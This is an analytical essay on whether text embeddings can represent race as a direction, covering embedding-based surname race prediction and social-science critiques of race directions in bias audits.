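Text embeddings can also predict race directly. American researchers often need to estimate the racial make-up of a group of people from their surnames and addresses. The standard method looks up each surname in a census table, but the table leaves out about 10% of the population, and for them the method relies on the address alone. In *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction*, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) covered these unlisted surnames with the embedding model E5-Large, which turns any name into 1,024 numbers. A small neural network then converts the numbers into probabilities for six categories: white, Black, Hispanic, Asian, American Indian or Alaska Native, and other.

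One version is trained on the census table of surnames. The most accurate version uses full names and was trained on two million voters in Alabama, Georgia, Louisiana and South Carolina who had reported their race. Dasanaike and Imai tested it on voters in North Carolina and Florida. The table shows the average error, in percentage points, when they estimated each group's share of a neighbourhood's voters with unlisted surnames.

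| Group | North Carolina, standard method | North Carolina, full names | Florida, standard method | Florida, full names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 13.7 | 7.6 | 12.2 | 7.5 |
| Black | 10.0 | 5.3 | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Hispanic | 12.2 | 3.0 | 8.1 | 5.3 |
| Asian | 6.2 | 2.8 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The gain for Hispanic voters in Florida is probably smaller because Hispanic people make up a smaller share of voters in the four training states.

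This approach avoids several problems of a race direction. It handles six groups at once, learns from people's own answers instead of a researcher's seed words, and gives results that can be checked. In its simplest form, such a classifier would still contain directions. If each category r has a vector wᵣ and a constant cᵣ, the log of the ratio between the probabilities of two categories for a name x is

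(w₁ − w₂) · x + c₁ − c₂

which is a projection onto a difference vector, plus a constant. Each pair of categories gets its own direction, and six categories allow up to five independent ones. The network that Dasanaike and Imai used has two extra layers, so its boundaries between categories can also curve.

A high probability of "Black" for a name means that most people with that name are Black, whatever writers associate with them. A bias audit measures those associations, so an auditor could use the probabilities to choose seed names but would still have to measure the associations separately.

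## Whether race can be represented as a direction

The arithmetic behind a race direction works for any two lists of words, so being able to compute one is no evidence that it represents race. That depends on what race is. A researcher who calls the result a race direction makes five assumptions:

- Race has one dimension, so a single number can describe a word's racial association.
- The two ends are opposites, so a word that moves toward one moves away from the other.
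- The ends are comparable, so a score of 0.2 means as much at one end as at the other.
- The contrast is stable across texts, places and periods.
- Race can be separated from class, nation and religion.

Words for hot and cold would meet most of these conditions. Accounts of race in social science and philosophy give reasons to doubt that race meets any of the five, though some of these doubts matter much more for an audit than others.

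### Race as a social construct

Most social scientists hold that historical events, political power and colonial conquest created or shaped racial categories, and that these categories could have turned out differently. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, stress that race is still real. People go to prison for crossing national borders, for example, even though borders are also human inventions.

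American law, for example, limited naturalisation to a "free white person" from 1790, so courts had to decide who was white. Before 1952, lawyers could cite Iranians as an example to argue either for or against an immigrant's claim to be white.

*A Survey of Race, Racism, and Anti-Racism in NLP* (Field, Blodgett and colleagues, 2021) concludes that race has no "ground truth" labels. An auditor therefore can't check a race direction against the true racial meaning of a word and has to choose another standard, such as people's perceptions or their descriptions of themselves.

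Constructivism has critics too. Field and colleagues report that Saucier and colleagues consider the theory circular and rooted in academic discourse. For instance, defining race as the product of racial classification would be circular, because the word "racial" already presupposes race. These critics instead describe race as a set of practices inherited from colonialism, including violence, exploitation and segregation. If they are right, an embedding contains only what people wrote about those practices.

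Research cited in Kohler-Hausmann's *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019) found that many American undergraduates and members of the general public still think of race as biological. The people who wrote the texts in a corpus may therefore treat race as natural even if the researcher who audits it doesn't.

### The five assumptions

When sociologists speak of several dimensions of race, they mean the different things the word "race" can refer to, not directions in space. Hanna and colleagues adapt a list of these dimensions by the sociologist Wendy Roth. The last column of the table suggests where each might enter the text an embedding is trained on.

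| Dimension | What it is | Where it might appear |
|---|---|---|
| Racial identity | The group a person feels part of | Memoirs, personal posts |
| Self-classification | The box a person ticks on a form | Reports of official statistics |
| Observed race | The race others take a person to be | News stories, police descriptions |
| Reflected race | The race a person thinks others see | Accounts of being mistreated |
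| Phenotype | Skin colour, hair and other features | Fiction, fashion writing |

A person's racial identity can differ from the race others observe. Hanna and colleagues mention studies in which the race people reported for themselves didn't match their medical records or death certificates. Writers mostly describe other people, so an embedding probably reflects observed race more than identity. This makes it less suitable for studying voting or political identity than for studying stereotypes. Even observed race needs more than one direction when there are more than two groups.

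The assumption that the two ends of a race direction are opposites comes from the method's use of antonyms. Kozlowski and colleagues list black/white as an antonym pair, like masculine/feminine. The colours are opposites in ordinary usage, but a person can have one Black parent and one white parent, and US federal standards have let people report more than one race since 1997.

Late nineteenth-century American censuses placed some people between the two groups, counting them as "mulattoes", "quadroons" and "octoroons", terms for fractions of Black ancestry that Hanna and colleagues connect to the eugenics of the period. A word, by contrast, can fall in the middle of a race direction because it is linked about equally to both groups or to neither, so "segregation", which has strong links to both, could land in the same place as "spoon".

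Treating Black and white as opposites in American texts has a historical basis, because law and custom defined the two categories against each other. Kohler-Hausmann quotes the legal scholar Cheryl Harris, who described whiteness under slavery as the attribute of free human beings. Other pairs, such as Asian and Hispanic, were defined against each other much less.

The two ends of a race direction are comparable only arithmetically, since swapping the groups changes only the sign of each score. Hanna and colleagues object to the same symmetry in mathematical definitions of fairness, which require equal statistics for every group and so treat the groups as interchangeable, although race is a hierarchy. A link between white people and "redneck" may be as strong as one between Black people and "criminal", but someone with a reputation for crime can lose a job or their freedom.

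A symmetrical scale can measure an unequal relationship, as dollars do for a pay gap, but equal scores don't necessarily mean equal harm. The scores can also be lopsided, with one pole accounting for most of their variation.

The easiest assumption to refute is that a race direction is stable over time. Field and colleagues cite research finding that Black and white American children did not have clearly different names before the 1970s. A list of today's Black and white names would still produce a direction in embeddings trained on texts from the 1930s, but that direction would have little to do with race.

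Official categories and people's answers also change. In 1960 the census began asking Americans to state their own race instead of having an interviewer decide it. Hanna and colleagues also cite evidence that people who lose a job or go to prison may "darken" their answers in later surveys, while those whose income rises may "lighten" them.

If a historian defines the race axis with the same seed words for a whole century, the meanings of those words may change over that time. Choosing new seed words for each decade changes the axis itself. In both cases, "lawyer" could move along the axis even if people kept writing about lawyers in the same way.

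Separating race from nation is difficult even in principle. Desmond and Emirbayer (2009), in *What is Racial Domination*, define race as a category based on physical appearance or ancestry, and note that ancestry often includes tribal, regional or national ties. Under this definition, some of the geographic meaning in a word pair like African/European is part of race and isn't an error.

Religion and ethnicity raise the same problem. The American census doesn't count "Jewish" as a race, but Field and colleagues note that some language researchers classify antisemitism as a form of racism. They also cite surveys in which two thirds of people who identified as Hispanic considered it part of their racial background. A researcher who wanted to remove everything except race from a direction would first have to decide what counts as race, which can't be determined from the vectors.

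### What subtraction isolates

Sen and Wasow (2016) propose in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'* that researchers treat race as a composite and study its elements separately. Wasow (2015), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks' featured on Vox*, quotes a summary that lists skin colour, neighbourhood, language and socioeconomic status among these elements.

The proposal responds to a problem in the statistics of cause and effect. Many statisticians accept something as a cause only if an experimenter could, at least in principle, change it, but nobody can assign people a race at random. Race also affects people from birth, so a researcher who controls for their education or income may be removing part of its effect. Sen and Wasow therefore suggest either exposing people to a racial cue, such as a name on a résumé, or comparing members of one racial group who differ in a single element of race.

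Wasow and Sen (2025), in *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, show how closely a cue can track a category. About 90% of Americans with the surname Washington are Black, and 98% of those named Yoder are white. ("Washington" would still be a terrible seed word, because in most texts it is a city or a government.)

The result can depend on which component of race a study measures. Wasow and Sen give an example from research on economic inequality in Latin America and the Caribbean. In Haiti, where most people identify as Black, skin tone explains more of the variation than racial and ethnic categories do. In Guatemala, where the population is more evenly divided between Indigenous and Mestizo people, the categories explain more.

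The same idea helps to explain what a difference vector contains. Suppose the vector for each group term is the sum of a part c, which all words for people share, and one vector for each of n sticks:

black = c + b₁ + … + bₙ

white = c + w₁ + … + wₙ

Then

black − white = (b₁ − w₁) + … + (bₙ − wₙ)

Subtracting one group term's vector from another's cancels what the two terms share, along with any component of race that is the same for both groups. The result still combines all the components that differ, in whatever proportions the text gives them.

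To isolate one stick, a researcher could borrow Sen and Wasow's comparison within a group. Subtracting low-status Black names from high-status Black names would give a class direction while keeping race roughly constant. But this works for the whole vocabulary only if class makes the same difference in both groups. Suppose the average vectors for four sets of names are:

| | Low status | High status |
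|---|---|---|
| White names | (1, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Black names | (2, 1) | (2, 2) |

Suppose the Black minus white vector is (1, 0) among low-status names and (1, −1) among high-status names, a difference of 45 degrees. The race direction then depends on the class of the names on the list, and no single vector represents race without class. A researcher could check for this in a real embedding by using the names that Elder and Hayes had people rate for race and social characteristics.

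Kohler-Hausmann makes a similar objection to the bundle-of-sticks metaphor. A bundle is still the same bundle if someone replaces one stick, but a social category may get its meaning from how its parts fit together. In *When Your Epistemology Won't Cooperate with Reality*, Pepinsky (2014) endorses Sen and Wasow's approach but thinks their experiments change the conditions in which people encounter and understand race, without changing race or its sticks.

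### Switching race and nothing else

Courts and social scientists often define discrimination with a counterfactual. By this definition, a landlord discriminated against a Black applicant if the applicant would have got the flat had they been white and otherwise identical. Kohler-Hausmann argues that this definition is wrong because it rests on a misunderstanding of what race is.

Kohler-Hausmann's "Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination" takes its title from a 1984 television sketch in which the comedian wears white make-up, and shops give him free newspapers and a bank lends him $50,000 without identification. The sketch changes the outward signs of his race, as résumé experiments do by changing names. Kohler-Hausmann objects that a person's race has shaped their schooling, neighbourhood and medical care since before birth, so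 "the same person, but white" has no clear meaning. It is like asking how Uruguay would fare if it were Germany but otherwise unchanged.

Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, tried to avoid this difficulty by studying perceived race. An experimenter can change what an employer believes about an applicant's race, even though they can't change the applicant's life history.

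Kohler-Hausmann replies that the employer still doesn't see two identical people. Suppose both résumés list a high school diploma. Because of segregation and neglect, schools in Black neighbourhoods are on average worse funded or worse regarded, and an employer who knows this may value the two diplomas differently. Naming a mostly white school on both résumés wouldn't solve the problem, because it would raise other questions about the Black applicant.

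In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) trace the problem to modularity, the assumption in causal diagrams that a researcher can change one link without altering the others. They imagine that every Catholic stops going to Sunday Mass and goes to a synagogue on Saturdays instead. Under modularity, "Catholic" would keep its present meaning and all its other effects. But Mass is part of what makes Catholicism what it is, so Hu and Kohler-Hausmann call the relation constitutive, like that between hydrogen and water, rather than causal.

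They argue that race and sex work the same way. Disliking attached earlobes is a private quirk, because earlobe shape has no social meaning. If society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, the same dislike could become discrimination.

Kohler-Hausmann still thinks résumé experiments can provide evidence of discrimination, because most people believe that applicants with the same credentials deserve the same treatment. On this view, though, the experiments don't measure the effect of race alone. The dispute has practical consequences because, according to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann in *What is perceived when race is perceived*, some US Supreme Court justices define one legal form of discrimination as an outcome caused by race. *Causal agnosticism about race* takes a middle position and recommends withholding judgement on whether race is a cause, because race often violates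 the conditions for causal inference.

### Whether the argument reaches words

Projecting "lawyer" onto a race direction compares the word's contexts in existing text with those of two sets of seed words. This doesn't involve changing anyone's race, so the argument against switching race doesn't apply.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's account even gives a reason to measure a newspaper's racial associations. They count people's association of mathematics with men as part of what it means for mathematics to be "a male-y thing". By the same reasoning, the newspaper's associations are part of the social meaning of race, so a researcher studying that meaning should measure them.

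But some other operations on the same vectors do depend on switching. Kozlowski and colleagues explain directions by starting from "hockey", adding "affluence" and subtracting "poverty", which leads to "lacrosse". Adding a race direction to "lawyer" to look for its Black counterpart would assume modularity, meaning that race can change while everything else about the word stays fixed.

Removing class from a race direction makes a similar assumption. The adjusted direction is supposed to show how a text would contrast Black and white people if it didn't also contrast rich and poor. But in a society where race and wealth were unrelated, writers would probably use the words "Black" and "white" differently. The adjusted direction therefore isn't a purer measure of race, though it can still be useful for checking how much of a score overlaps with class.

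The argument applies most directly to language models. When a researcher changes only the name at the top of a résumé, the model's vectors for the other words can change too. The same credential can then have a different representation for each applicant, much as with Kohler-Hausmann's employer. With an open model, a researcher can measure how far the vector for "diploma" moves when the name changes, which nobody can do with an employer.

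### The charge of entrenching categories

Another criticism is that an audit can strengthen the categories it uses. Hanna and colleagues warn that when researchers adopt racial categories uncritically, people forget the categories' political history and come to see them as natural. They give the example of the census, which helps set racial boundaries and also counts the people within them. Another of their examples is genetic ancestry tests, whose customers often take the results as statements about race despite scientists' warnings.

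Field and colleagues found that the habits Hanna and colleagues worry about occur throughout language research. Of the 79 papers they surveyed, 11 took names from the same three earlier studies. Some of the most widely used names, which became a standard way to define race, go back to the 1990s, when introductory psychology students judged which names were more likely to belong to white or Black Americans. Caliskan and colleagues dropped the rarer Black names, and later papers reused the shorter list without mentioning the omission.

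People can also use racial labels from official data without knowing how they were assigned. The best-known dispute about algorithmic fairness concerns COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Its critics and defenders both relied on racial labels from a Florida county, and one of the journalists who started the dispute told Hanna and colleagues that he didn't know how the county had assigned them.

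A race direction gives every word in the language a racial score, so readers who see "opera" and "rap" at opposite ends of a chart may mistake the chart for a fact about music or about people. Antoniak and Mimno also warn that using names to stand for race can distort the picture of a text and further entrench racial categories.

The charge is plausible, but these works support it mainly by analogy, and none shows that an embedding audit changed how anyone thinks about race. Hanna and colleagues also don't want researchers to stop measuring race, since researchers need racial data to find out whom a system harms.

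They also reject a proposal to replace race with "race-like" categories that an algorithm would find in data on segregation, because people would interpret the new categories as race anyway and the old ones would continue to affect people's lives. The same objection applies to using automatic clusters of first names in place of race.

### The relational defence

The best answer to many of these criticisms is that a race direction was meant to describe how words relate to one another, not to describe people. Kozlowski and colleagues base their method on a relational theory of meaning, which they trace to the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure. On this theory, no word has a meaning by itself. "Posh" means what it does because it is close to "wealth" but closer to "style", and far from "plain" and "cheap". An embedding also represents words by their positions relative to one another.

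A race direction measures a contrast that people in a culture draw in their language. Measuring this contrast doesn't require Black and white people to be opposites or race to exist in nature, just as a researcher can study how English writers contrasted witches with saints without believing in witches.

The defence also holds that using a race axis doesn't imply that race has only one dimension. Kozlowski and colleagues see a culture as having hundreds or thousands of overlapping distinctions, and a researcher can draw as many axes as needed. Each axis measures one contrast without ruling out the others.

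Overlap between race and class becomes a finding instead of a flaw. If two directions are nearly at right angles, the text treats the distinctions as unrelated, and a smaller angle indicates a connection. Kozlowski and colleagues cite the literature on intersectionality, which holds that nobody can understand social categories in isolation, and suggest comparing words that score high on both affluence and masculinity with words that score high on affluence and femininity. (With race, the angle is only informative if the seed words don't build the connection in, as a list containing "homeless" would.)

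They apply the same reasoning to stereotypes. Embeddings contain harmful stereotypes because they accurately reflect cultures that are full of them. Someone studying culture therefore rarely has a reason to remove the stereotypes, but a developer building a recruitment tool does.

This position is closer to constructivism than the criticisms suggest. Kohler-Hausmann describes race as a system of social meanings, and language is an obvious place to look for such a system. Hanna and colleagues also call race "relational", but they mean relations between groups of people, which institutions such as courts, schools and housing markets maintain. An embedding represents relations between words, so a discriminatory mortgage rule affects the vectors only if people write about it, and even then it may not.

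The defence also assumes that the contrast comes from the culture, but the researcher chooses which words to subtract. Subtracting "European" from "black" would produce an axis even if no writer had ever contrasted the two. A test on held-out words, like the one Dev and Phillips ran with names, would help to show that the contrast is present in the text.

An embedding also depends on who wrote its training text. Field and colleagues point out that Wikipedia's editors come mainly from countries with white majorities. An embedding trained on Wikipedia reflects how those editors write about race, which may differ a lot from how Black Americans or South Africans write about it.

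Antoniak and Mimno defend seed words on more practical grounds. Reducing race to a list of names simplifies it, but researchers sometimes do this to measure biases that nobody would otherwise examine. They consider seed words useful and "probably unavoidable", but expect researchers to define the concept, weigh the risks, compare alternative words and publish their reasons. Their argument is strongest where the alternative is no audit at all, and weaker where a résumé experiment could test the same system directly.

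### Three claims of increasing strength

Some claims require more of the five assumptions than others. For example, an embedding trained on a newspaper's text might place "eviction" toward the Black pole, and a company might use the same vectors in a program that screens tenants.

| Claim | Assumptions about race | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| These words are contrasted in this way in this text | None | Reliable vectors and a check on word frequency |
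| This group is associated with these traits | Some, depending on the wording | Seed words that really stand for the group |
| This system is racially biased | All five, if the direction is the only evidence | Evidence of how the system behaves, and a standard of fairness |

The weakest claim is that "eviction" appears in contexts more like those of one word list than those of the other. This claim is about vocabulary, and the relational defence fully supports it. The researcher should still name the seed words. The result needs to be stable only within the newspaper, because the claim covers no other text.

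To say that a newspaper associates Black people with eviction, a researcher has to show that the seed words refer to Black people rather than, for example, a colour. Reporting how close "eviction" is to each group's seed words separately avoids assuming that the groups are opposites.

The remaining assumptions matter only if the researcher makes further claims. Comparing the result with one from a 1950 newspaper requires the contrast to be stable over time, and comparing the strength of Black and white stereotypes requires the two ends of the direction to be comparable. A conclusion about Asian people would need another direction. Claiming that the association is about race and not poverty requires the two to be separable. If the newspaper mostly covers evictions in poor Black neighbourhoods, its text does associate Black people with eviction, partly because of poverty.

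The claim that the screening program is racially biased is partly a moral judgement. Kohler-Hausmann calls discrimination a "thick" ethical concept, meaning that it both describes an action and evaluates it, as "chivalry" does. Applying the concept requires knowing what race means in a particular society and having a view about how landlords ought to treat people, neither of which can be derived from the properties of a vector.

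Inferring the program's bias from the race direction alone requires making all five assumptions and showing that the program uses that direction. Submitting matched applications under different names avoids most of these requirements.
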